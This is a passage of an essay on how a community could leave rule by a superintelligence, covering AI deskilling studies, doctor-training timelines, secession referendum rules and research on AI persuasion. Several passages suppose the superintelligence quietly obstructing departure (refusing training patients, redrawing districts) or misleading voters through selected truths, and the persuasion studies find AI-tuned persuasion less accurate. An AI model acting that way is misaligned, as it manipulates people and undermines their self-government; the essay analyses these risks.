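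### Doctors who work beside AI

Colonoscopy gives researchers a convenient way to look for lost skill, because it is easy to count how often a doctor searching the bowel with a camera finds an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics installed AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on certain days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

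The software may not have caused the fall. The clinics saw different patients in the two periods, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for every difference. Poland also suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the doctors didn't find significantly fewer advanced growths, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

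Another reason for doubt is that the doctors did worse than before even with the software on, finding adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. Such software usually helps, so a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work it had already made worse.

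Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 per cent of patients in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with the software and fell to 36.3 per cent without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

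The Norwegian trial wasn't randomized either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues think the Norwegian and Polish results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. Doctors may search less carefully while the software is still part of their work and recover once it is permanently removed.

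That would be good news for a community whose doctors had worked beside AI. But all the doctors in both studies had learned colonoscopy and went on doing it themselves. If a superintelligence had done every colonoscopy for thirty years, nobody would have a skill to recover, and the community would have to teach it from the beginning.

### Learning with AI help

Beginners who let an AI do the work seem to learn less. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about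 finding errors in code, the skill officials would most need if they had to check a machine's work.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Groups of programmers who left most of the writing or error-fixing to it averaged 24 to 39 per cent, while groups who asked it to explain things averaged 65 to 86 per cent. Each group had only two to seven members. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

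Larger experiments had similar results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial that Bastani and colleagues ran with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the other students while they had it, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults an AI assistant for fraction problems, then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, which analysed 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. The decline was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers.

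The effect was modest and came after about fifteen minutes of use. The participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Trainee doctors would know from the start that they would one day have to work alone.

Other experiments have found gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who used AI learned more in the same amount of time, and still did better a week later when working without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a wounded kidney outside the body while AI showed them the path an expert's needle would take, and they outperformed a control group even in tests without the guidance. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten studies of programming courses and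 found a small average gain that could easily be due to chance.

The mixed results make sense if people learn by doing the hard part themselves. In *Borrowed or kept?*, participants who had to work out their own position before consulting AI later reasoned unaided about as well as people who had never used it, while those told to adopt its text did worse. The community could use the superintelligence as a teacher, as long as students still did the work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that exams without AI could check this. Among 10,419 competitive programmers followed from 2018 to 2025, those who showed more signs of using AI tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite contests, where AI is banned. This is only a correlation, but such exams do seem to identify people who used AI to practise rather than to avoid practice.

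None of this research covers people who grew up under a government that did everything for them. Many of the experiments lasted an hour or less, and they tested programming, mathematics and medical procedures more than the skills of a judge or a finance minister. They are better evidence about how to train the community's first officials than about how much its members' abilities would have declined.

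### Institutions, records and supplies

Governments in 2026 were far from the superintelligent order. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, with uses of generative AI rising from 32 to 282 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). The White House budget office's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double its total for the previous year (ExecutiveGov, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*).

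These counts show how fast AI spread, but not how much the agencies depended on it. A program that summarises e-mails and one that helps to decide benefit claims each count as one use. GAO requires a person to review what AI writes for its audits. Most officials in 2026 had learned their jobs before they had chatbots to help, so a state that gave up AI then would have been slower and short of some specialists but would still have had a working civil service. A community that left the superintelligent order a generation later might not have one.

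Even a capable organization can forget how to do something it once did routinely. In the 1980s American nuclear weapons factories made a secret material known as Fogbank. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly all the people who understood it had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, partly because the original recipe had depended on an impurity whose importance the first workers had never noticed and so couldn't have written down. A hospital or tax office probably also depends on many practices that its staff have never noticed or recorded.

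New states usually avoid much of this by keeping the old state's laws and offices for a while, as the Irish Free State did with British law in 1922. The community might not be able to do the same, because a superintelligence could apply a million-page tax code, adjusted to every household, that no human lawyer could read in a lifetime. Before independence, the community would need a much shorter code, and land registers, medical histories and court judgments in a form its own clerks could search. The superintelligence could produce these quickly, but human officials would then have to use them for a year or two to find out what was missing.

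Supplies raise a similar problem, even if the community can buy what it needs. To prescribe a drug safely, doctors need to know its dose and dangers but not how it works. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Somebody also has to repair the machines, and if the order's operating theatres have no controls for a human surgeon, the community needs different theatres. It would also need older or simpler software, because ordinary programs are useful only if its programmers can find the errors in them.

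### Communities that choose their technology

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, have lived for generations beside a society with far more technology. They use some of it themselves. Michigan Public (2013) describes Amish people in Pennsylvania with battery-powered lights on their buggies, a propane forklift, and voicemail that one man checks about four times a day. According to The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, the Amish care less about how a device works than about what adopting it would do to the community.

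They also have a regular procedure for deciding. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes how a church district of about 16 to 20 households usually makes the decision. Twice a year its members review their shared rules, including those on technology. A bishop can affect the pace of change but can't decide for the church. The rules depend on the setting as well as the device, so a church might forbid power tools in a home workshop but let a builder use them on outsiders' houses.

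The community could run its ban on advanced AI in a similar way. Its members could judge a program by whether the people who use it could still do the job if it stopped working, rather than by how clever it is. A program that flags suspicious X-rays might pass if doctors regularly read some X-rays without it, and fail if the hospital had stopped teaching them how. It would be important to repeat the review every year, because people who start out using a program as an assistant can gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves.

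Hutterites, who belong to the same religious tradition, live in farming colonies that hold property in common, mainly in western Canada and the northern United States. They use modern farm machinery, though many colonies restrict television and the internet. When a colony reaches about 150 people, it usually buys land, builds on it and sends half its members to live there. The new colony therefore starts with housing, equipment and experienced managers, and is better prepared than most seceding groups.

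But neither group runs a state. The Amish pay income and property taxes, travel on public roads and rely on public courts. They largely support their own elderly, and Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965. They go to ordinary hospitals, often paying the bills with help from their churches. They train no doctors, because their children normally leave school after the eighth grade. Canadian Hutterites use public health insurance, and many of their colonies have teachers from the public school system. The surrounding country provides the police and army that protect both groups.

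The Amish and Hutterites are good evidence that communities can refuse convenient technology for a long time and survive, even while their neighbours use it. But they rely on outsiders to staff hospitals and criminal courts, so they are poor evidence that people who refuse such technology could do that work themselves. Their position is more like that of a self-governing district within the superintelligent order than that of an independent state.

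### How long it would take to train the doctors

Rebuilding the medical profession could be slow. Suppose a community of 300,000 has no doctors and wants 3.5 per 1,000 people, a little below the average for rich countries. It needs 1,050. If training takes ten years and 105 people start each year from year 0, the tenth group starts in year 9, and the community doesn't have all its doctors until year 19.

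More generally, if the community needs *N* doctors, admits *I* students a year and trains them for *T* years, the last doctor qualifies in year *T* + *N*/*I* − 1. Admitting 210 a year would bring this forward to year 14. Even if all 1,050 started at once, they would not qualify until year 10.

| Year | Doctors qualified | Doctors per 1,000 people | What they might take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 0.35 | A few local clinics |
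| 13 | 420 | 1.4 | Family medicine and routine births |
| 17 | 840 | 2.8 | Most hospital care |
| 19 | 1,050 | 3.5 | The whole service |

The calculation assumes that the population stays the same and that nobody drops out, emigrates or dies. If one student in ten dropped out, the community would have to admit about 117 a year. With 3,000 births a year, even 105 students would be 3.5 per cent of each age group, more than twice the share that enters medical school in Britain. The community would also need nurses, engineers and teachers from the same age groups.

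Some assumptions are too pessimistic. The community might still have a few human doctors, or might hire some from abroad. It might also manage with fewer doctors, since Japan has about 2.6 per 1,000 people and one of the lowest child death rates in the world. The community would pass that ratio in year 17. But in year 19 its most experienced doctors would have been qualified for only nine years, and a difficult operation needs someone who has done many like it.

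The community wouldn't have to wait 19 years for independence. It could take over each service once it had the people to run it, and keep hiring the order's hospitals until then. Courts need far fewer people than hospitals. European countries typically have around 20 professional judges per 100,000 inhabitants, and at that rate the community would need about 60. In England, volunteer magistrates with a few days' initial training and a legal adviser decide most criminal cases, so human courts could start with minor offences within a year or two. Starting with the courts would also do more for self-government than starting with the hospitals.

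A plan like this depends on the order's cooperation, because students can't become doctors without treating patients. The order could refuse to let students treat its patients, arguing that it would treat them better itself, and the refusal wouldn't look like sabotage. Adults among the 120,000 who voted to leave could volunteer as patients, with the superintelligence stepping in only to prevent serious harm, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. Children can't volunteer, so students should treat them only late in their training and under the closest supervision.

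It would be much easier to keep the skill than to rebuild it. If doctors work for 35 years, a service of 1,050 needs only 30 new ones a year, or 1 per cent of each age group. A community that had kept training that many under the superintelligent order could take over its hospitals almost at once, provided the doctors had also kept treating patients. Pilots who rely on autopilots face the same problem. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often after it noticed more errors in manual flying.

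## Who votes and how large a majority is needed

A community that has trained its own doctors and judges still has to show that its people want to leave. Choice theorists rely on a vote for this, but somebody first has to decide who is entitled to take part. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked in 1956 that the people cannot decide anything until somebody decides who they are. If people disagree about who should be included, a vote on that raises the same question again.

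### Drawing a line around the voters

Suppose that 160,000 of the community's 200,000 voters turn out, and 88,000 of them, or 55 per cent, vote to leave the superintelligent order. The port, which prefers the order, cast 40,000 of those votes, only 12,000 of them for leaving. If the organisers had left out the port, 63 per cent would have voted to leave. If they had instead added a neighbouring town where 4,000 of 25,000 voters wanted to leave, the share would have fallen to 49.7 per cent and the proposal would have lost, even though nobody had changed their mind.

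In Beran's view, the initial boundary matters little because recursive secession can correct it. This helps the port, but somebody also has to draw the boundary for each new vote, and a determined organiser can keep drawing boundaries around streets of supporters until the pieces are too small to govern.

Wellman's two conditions rule out some boundaries for the vote but don't determine which one to use. *Self-Determination, Dissent, and the Problem of Population Transfers* (Lister, 2015) quotes a short statement of his view, which gives the right to secede to "any group" whose departure leaves both sides able to govern. The community might be able to govern itself with the port, without it, or with the neighbouring town added, and the separatists would naturally choose the boundary that wins them the vote.

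Leaving out the port may be less unfair than it sounds, because it would cut the number of voters under a government they rejected from 72,000 to 56,000. The abuse to worry about is drawing the border to include a reluctant district because it has the waterworks.

Some theorists identify the group before anyone votes. Copp requires an existing society, and the philosopher Margaret Moore (2015) requires a political "people". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of such a people must share a political identity, have a history of cooperation, be willing and able to govern a territory, and occupy land there justly. Identifying the group first would stop separatists from choosing a convenient electorate, but people would then argue about whether the port belongs to the community. The port's residents may share schools and businesses with everyone else and still reject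 the project of living without advanced AI.

Governments usually use a boundary that already exists, as they did for the votes in Quebec, Montenegro, New Caledonia and Alberta. Such boundaries can be arbitrary, but nobody drew them to win the referendum. A superintelligence that wanted to prevent a departure could redraw its districts years ahead so that none had a majority for leaving. The community should therefore insist on the boundaries as they stood before anyone proposed secession.

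The organisers also have to decide which residents may vote. In New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the indigenous Kanak people feared that newcomers from France would outvote them. A 1998 agreement limited the independence referendums mainly to Kanaks and long-settled residents, which excluded roughly one in six registered voters in 2018. When France tried in 2024 to loosen a similar restriction on provincial elections, more than a dozen people died in the unrest that followed. The community might need a residence rule too, so that opponents of AI couldn't move in just before the vote. But a long waiting period would exclude people who will have to live with the result.

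Groups with their own earlier agreements raise a further difficulty. In 1995 the Cree of northern Quebec held a separate referendum, and about 96 per cent voted against being taken out of Canada. In 2026 an Alberta court blocked a separatist petition because nobody had properly consulted First Nations about their treaty rights (Geo News, *Canada's oil-rich Alberta rejects independence bid*, 2026). If some of the community's members hold their land under their own agreement with the superintelligent order, a majority of their neighbours can't simply cancel it by vote.

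The rest of the state's population also has a stake. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec couldn't lawfully secede on its own, even after a clear vote to leave. Such a vote would require negotiations in which neither the majority in Quebec nor the majority in Canada would trump the other. Both populations would have a voice, but the negotiations could fail, and the court declined to say what would happen then.

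The court's reasoning only partly applies to the community. It found that Quebec had no right to secede under international law, in part because Quebeckers had full access to government. It left open whether a people could secede if its state denied it any meaningful exercise of self-determination, and the community might be in that position under the superintelligent order.

### The case for half the votes plus one

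In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. Any higher threshold treats the options unequally. If leaving requires a share *q* of the votes, each vote to stay counts as much as *q*/(1 − *q*) votes to leave. At 60 per cent, a vote to stay counts as much as one and a half votes to leave, and at two-thirds it counts as much as two.

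Choice theorists have a particular reason to dislike supermajority requirements, which let a minority keep the majority under a government it rejects. Under a two-thirds rule, a region where 66 per cent voted to leave would have to stay.

Past practice is also inconsistent. Newfoundland joined Canada with 52 per cent of the vote, but Canadian governments have said that a province would need more than a bare majority to leave. Quebec's legislature passed a law in 2000 that requires only half the valid votes plus one. In 2026 the Quebec MP Christine Normandin argued in the federal parliament that democratic votes are generally decided this way, according to Western Standard's *Parti Québécois leader defends Alberta independence referendum, criticizes Carney's comments*.

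May's theorem doesn't settle how large a majority secession should require, because it applies only if the options deserve equal treatment. A threshold above a simple majority would be justified if leaving by mistake were much worse than staying by mistake.

### The case for a higher bar

Most constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that requiring an "enhanced majority" makes reformers address the interests of minorities before changing the rules that protect them. Secession takes a whole constitution away from the people who voted to stay, so it would be odd for secession to be easier than amending one clause.

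The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that if a constitution lets regions leave, a discontented minority will threaten to go whenever it loses a vote instead of persuading others. Buchanan replies that supermajorities and waiting periods can make the threat too difficult to use casually. Sunstein's concern hardly applies to the community, because a threat to leave would give it almost no bargaining power over the superintelligent order.

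Two constitutions contain hedges of the kind Buchanan describes. Article 39 of Ethiopia's constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the legislature of the people concerned, then a majority in a referendum that the federal government must hold within three years. The encyclopedia's entry mistakenly describes this as two supermajorities and a waiting period. Nobody has seceded under the article. The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, lets Nevis leave if two-thirds of its voters agree. In 1998, 61.8 per cent voted to leave (2,427 to 1,498), so Nevis stayed.

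Leaving may also be hard to undo, since a second referendum can't bring back people who die in a failed first winter. It seems reckless to take such a step on a majority that one bad month could reverse, and the community's 16,000-vote margin would disappear if one voter in twenty changed sides.

But staying can be hard to undo too. If the last doctors who can work without advanced AI retire under the superintelligent order, the next generation may have no realistic chance to leave. The order, however, could easily take back a community that left. So the argument from irreversibility supports requiring a larger majority to leave suddenly and a smaller one to start training people who could make leaving possible.

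The required majority might also depend on how the state has behaved. Bossacoma Busquets (2019), in *Morality and Legality of Secession*, proposes a right to secede for minority nations, with conditions that become less strict the more unjustly the state treats them. The community need not be a nation, so his theory may not cover it. Still, a theorist who considers uncontrolled rule by a superintelligence a mild injustice could borrow the idea and require a smaller majority.

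Montenegro shows how a higher threshold can work. In 2006 its government wanted to leave the union with Serbia, but many Montenegrins were opposed. The European Union persuaded both camps to accept a threshold of 55 per cent of the valid votes, with a turnout above half. Independence received 55.5 per cent on a turnout of 86.5 per cent, about 2,000 votes more than necessary, and Serbia recognised the new state within weeks. The rule worked partly because everyone knew the threshold beforehand. It was still risky, because a result of 53 per cent would have left a majority for independence inside a union it had voted to end.

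Canadian law does not set a specific majority for secession. In 1995 Quebec voted against sovereignty by 50.6 to 49.4 per cent, on a turnout of 93.5 per cent. The margin was 54,288 votes, fewer than the number of ballots rejected as invalid. Three years later the Supreme Court asked for a "clear" majority on a clear question but left politicians to judge what was clear. Parliament then passed the Clarity Act. *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity* (Department of Justice Canada, 2000), as it is formally titled, gives the House of Commons 30 days to decide whether a proposed question is clear. After the vote, the House decides whether the majority was clear, taking into account its size, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant.

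A flexible standard can take account of unusual circumstances, such as a boycott or a flood on polling day. But the House of Commons applies the standard after seeing the result, and that result threatens its own country. In May 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney said that half plus one would not be enough under the act, although the act sets no figure. If the superintelligent order could decide after the vote whether 55 per cent was clear, the community could rely only on the order's goodwill. A threshold that both sides accept in advance, as in Montenegro, protects the weaker party better.

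### Turnout

In the community's vote, 44 per cent of eligible voters chose to leave. Nobody knows what the 40,000 who didn't vote wanted. If more than 28,000 of them, or 70 per cent, opposed leaving, then so did a majority of the electorate. That seems unlikely unless opponents stayed away on purpose, because only 45 per cent of those who voted were against leaving.

Low turnout can make a result far less representative. If 20,000 people voted and 11,000 of them said yes, leaving would again win 55 per cent, but with the support of only about one eligible voter in eighteen. People who have lived for decades under a superintelligence that needed nothing from them may be out of the habit of voting, so the community has reason to guard against such a result.

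The obvious safeguard, a minimum turnout, gives opponents a reason to stay at home. Suppose half the electorate must vote. If the 72,000 opponents turn out, they lose. If they all stay at home, turnout falls to 44 per cent and the vote fails, although no one has changed their mind. Requiring yes votes from a minimum share of the whole electorate avoids this problem. If that share is 40 per cent, the 88,000 supporters win whatever their opponents do. Britain used such a rule in 1979 for a vote on giving Scotland its own assembly. Nearly 52 per cent voted yes, but they were only 33 per cent of the electorate, and Scotland didn't get its own legislature for another twenty years.

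Catalonia's referendum of 1 October 2017 shows why turnout figures need interpreting. The Catalan government had set no minimum turnout. Spain's Constitutional Court had suspended the vote, police seized ballot boxes and closed polling stations, and most opponents of independence stayed at home. The organisers reported 90 per cent in favour on a turnout of 43 per cent, so about 38 per cent of registered voters had said yes. Some people wanted to vote but couldn't, and others refused to because they considered the referendum illegitimate, but the figures don't show how many people were in each group. They are evidence of substantial support for independence, but not of majority support.

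### One result under several rules

| Rule | Yes votes required when 160,000 vote | Result with 88,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the votes cast plus one (Quebec's law) | 80,001 | Passes |
| 55 per cent of votes cast, with turnout above half (Montenegro) | 88,000 | Passes with none to spare |
| A majority of votes cast and 40 per cent of all voters (Scotland, 1979) | 80,001 | Passes |
| 60 per cent of votes cast | 96,000 | Fails |
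| More than half of all voters | 100,001 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of votes cast (Nevis) | 106,667 | Fails |
| A "clear" majority (Clarity Act) | No set number | Unknown until Parliament decides |

Wellman's condition is ambiguous here. The community fails it if a majority of the people in the territory must vote to leave, but passes if a majority of voters is enough. The second reading fits his argument better, because he compares the number of people each outcome would disappoint, and someone who doesn't vote has given no sign of being disappointed by either.

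For an opening vote, the best of these rules seems to be a simple majority that must also include at least 40 per cent of all eligible voters. It treats the two sides almost equally, opponents gain nothing by a boycott, and a small group can't take the whole community out. It is less convincing if there is only one vote before an irreversible step, because a margin of 16,000 votes may not last.

### Voting more than once

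In brief, Copp gives the right to secede to societies with "a stable desire for self-government". One vote can't show that a desire is stable, so there is a case for holding two.

The effect of repeating a vote depends on which result people may revisit. Suppose that changes of mood give a proposal a 30 per cent chance of winning on any given day. If separatists get three attempts and need only one win, their chance rises to about 66 per cent. If they need to win twice in a row, it falls to 9 per cent. Most people don't change their minds between votes, so the real effects would be smaller, but in the same direction. A rule that lets only one side try again works like a change in the threshold.

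New Caledonia's agreement allowed up to three votes on independence. Independence lost with 43.3 per cent in 2018 and 46.7 per cent in 2020, when turnout was nearly 86 per cent. Those two votes were a fair test because both sides took part. Pro-independence parties asked France to postpone the third because Kanak communities were mourning people who had died of Covid-19. France went ahead in December 2021, and supporters of independence stayed away. Turnout fell to 44 per cent, and 96.5 per cent of the votes were against independence, cast by about 41 per cent of registered voters. France treated the question as settled, but the main independence movement never accepted the result.

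A minimum gap between votes protects the winners from having to campaign again immediately. The law on Northern Ireland requires at least seven years between referendums on joining the Republic of Ireland. A promise never to hold another vote would go too far, because it would let people bind a later generation that never chose them. After Alberta's vote, Premier Danielle Smith promised only that she wouldn't call another while premier, according to AM800 CKLW's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026).

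Alberta's referendum on 19 October 2026 was meant as the first of two. Voters chose between remaining a province and starting the legal process for a binding vote on separation. Elections Alberta told them that the result wouldn't bind the government. On a turnout of 70.4 per cent, 74.9 per cent chose to remain and 25.1 per cent chose the second vote (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026, *Alberta referendum official results*). Support for the second vote reached 45 per cent in the district of Drayton Valley—Devon.

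Voting yes on a preliminary question of this sort has few consequences, so the result reveals little about who wants to leave. Some people chose the option of a second vote to express frustration with the federal government, according to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). Others may not have understood the question. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* poll, taken before the vote, half of respondents called the question confusing. On that question, 60 per cent said they would vote to stay, compared with 67 per cent on a plain question about staying or leaving. Under the Clarity Act, a vote that only gives a mandate to negotiate can't count as a clear decision to secede.

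The community would do better to ask directly in both votes. The first could be on whether to prepare for independence and take over services one by one. The final vote, held once people had seen the terms and the new clinics at work, would be on whether to complete the separation. Liechtenstein's constitution similarly lets any of the country's eleven communes start to secede by majority vote, and if the departure requires a treaty, the commune votes again after the negotiations.

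Under the earlier training timetable, the community could take over most hospital care in about year 17. By then, everyone who was at least a year old at the opening vote would be an adult. A final vote at that point would include most of the children whose safety the adults had been risking. Waiting that long would mean years of uncertainty, with doctors training for a country that may never exist. The community could also hold the final vote sooner and hire the order's hospitals afterwards.

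### What the losers are owed

If the community leaves, the 72,000 who voted to stay lose more than the losers of an ordinary election. Recursive secession helps those concentrated in one district. Switzerland has done this peacefully inside one country. In 1974 the people of the Jura region voted by 36,802 to 34,057 to leave the canton of Bern. The southern districts then voted to stay with Bern, and towns on the new border later held their own votes. Moutier voted to join Jura in 2017, but the authorities annulled that vote because of irregularities. It voted the same way in 2021 and joined Jura on 1 January 2026.

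Where people who lost the vote live scattered among those who won, some services could depend on a person's citizenship instead of where they live. A family that voted to stay could remain citizens of the superintelligent order and use its hospitals across the border, as the residents of Baarle could use the services of the country they left. That would answer much of the parent's complaint about child deaths. Police and courts could not work this way, because everyone on a street has to obey the same ones. If enough families used the order's hospitals, the community's own hospitals might also have too few patients to keep their surgeons in practice.

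Others will want to move. Lister uses "population transfer" to include people who leave during a secession without anyone forcing them. He argues that the new state may owe these people something even if it has persecuted nobody. They are leaving because they don't want to live under its government, which is much the same kind of reason that justified the secession. If that reason counts for the majority, it must also count for the minority, and the new state would commit a further injustice if it stopped them leaving. At a minimum, they need time to decide, a fair price for their homes and somewhere to go. The superintelligent order could offer all of them housing at little cost, but the community caused the move and should pay what it can.

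The new polity must also not push them out, whether by violence or by paperwork. In 1992 newly independent Slovenia removed about 25,000 residents from its register of permanent residents, mostly people from other Yugoslav republics who hadn't applied for citizenship in time. Many lost their jobs, pensions or health care. The new polity could avoid this by making every resident a citizen on independence day unless they declined.

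Under the Clarity Act, no minister may propose an amendment allowing a province to leave until the negotiations have dealt with borders, minority rights and the claims of Aboriginal peoples. The community could similarly publish its promises to the losing side before the opening vote, when it has a reason to be generous because it still needs some of their votes.

If the proposal fails, the order should let the 88,000 who wanted human government campaign again after an agreed interval and keep running the clinics and courts they have built. Otherwise they would have no means of winning a later vote.

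### Willingness and ability

A referendum measures whether people want independence, but not whether they can govern themselves. South Sudan's almost unanimous vote for independence did not prevent a civil war. A larger majority makes people more likely to accept hardship and pay taxes, but it doesn't supply the trained workers a new state needs, such as nurses.

Running the vote without advanced AI would still be a small test of the community's ability to govern itself. It would need an accurate register of 200,000 people, ballots that arrive on time, and a way to settle disputes. With 200 polling stations, each would have about 800 ballots, which a handful of people could count by hand in an evening. But even experienced officials make mistakes. In Alberta, more than 100 polling stations opened late and had to extend their hours.

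If everyone accepts a close result, including the people with guns, that is better evidence about the risk of civil war than the number of trained judges. Quebec's separatists, for example, accepted their narrow defeat in 1995. But if the superintelligent order keeps the voter register, counts the ballots and polices the streets, the vote will show only that the order can run a referendum.

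## What makes the vote informed and free

A referendum that people run and count by hand can still be a poor guide to what the community wants. Voters may not know what life would be like after leaving, or a very skilled persuader may have changed their minds the week before the vote. Choice theorists have written much more about who should vote than about what voters should know.

### What voters would need to know

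A patient's agreement to an operation counts if the doctor has explained the main risks and the alternatives, even if the patient then chooses badly. The same standard would suit the community's vote. If only wise decisions counted, the decision would pass to whoever is wisest, in this case the superintelligence. Under the patient's standard, voters would need forecasts of their health, income and safety after leaving, some idea of how wrong those forecasts could be, and a clear answer about whether they could come back.

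Voters need to know about unlikely disasters as well as the most likely outcome, because an unlikely disaster can matter more to each of them. Eight extra murders a year would add about 1 in 37,500 to a person's yearly risk of death. The 10 per cent chance of a disastrous first winter, described earlier, would add 1 in 1,000 in that winter alone, about as much as 37 years of the extra murders.

The 10 per cent is a guess, because forecasters have no past cases of people leaving a superintelligence to check it against. A range would be more honest. If the chance of disaster lies between 2 and 30 per cent, each person's risk lies between 1 in 5,000 and about 1 in 330. Average income is also hard to use, because a pensioner who depends on the order's payments needs to know who will pay her after independence, which a national average doesn't show.

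Voters also need to know who could return and on what terms. The order might let individuals move back at any time or only in the first few years, and it might let the whole community rejoin by a vote. Easy return makes leaving safer, so it would probably increase the vote to leave. It could also weaken the new polity, because its doctors, for example, could go back in the first hard winter.

Returning as a community should be about as hard as leaving. If leaving took two votes some years apart, a single vote in the middle of a crisis shouldn't be enough to undo it, provided emergency help arrives in the meantime. Returning also wouldn't bring back people who had died, and if the community's courts and clinics then closed, it would have to train new staff before it could leave again.

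### When the best forecaster is the government

The best forecasts would come from the order, which has a stake in the result of the vote. A human panel could cross-examine it, but most voters would lack the time and training to do so. The order could also mislead voters without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention.

Voters may ignore official warnings. In May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the Treasury forecast that a vote to leave would quickly cause a recession. Leave campaigners called this scaremongering, and no recession followed that year. Most economists think the Treasury's warning that Britain would be poorer in the long run has held up better, but many voters had stopped listening to either warning.

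Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If the order announced that a third of the community's nurses would move back within two years, nurses who had planned to stay might look for jobs across the border before the wards emptied.

Some forecasts concern the order's own conduct. Before Scotland's independence referendum in 2014, the British government said that an independent Scotland couldn't share the pound, and Scottish ministers called this a bluff. Economics couldn't settle the dispute, because the answer depended on what British ministers would do after a yes vote. Similarly, instead of predicting what insulin will cost after independence, the order should offer a price in writing, along with its terms for trade, rescue and return, which voters could then treat as promises.

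### How persuasive AI systems have become

Even a well-informed voter has to decide which facts matter, and a good persuader can influence that. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

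Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

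The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the control chat did. They beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

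The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their judgments of whether a partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

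The conversations also affected behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found sizable effects on political behaviour. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't always the ones that changed what people did.

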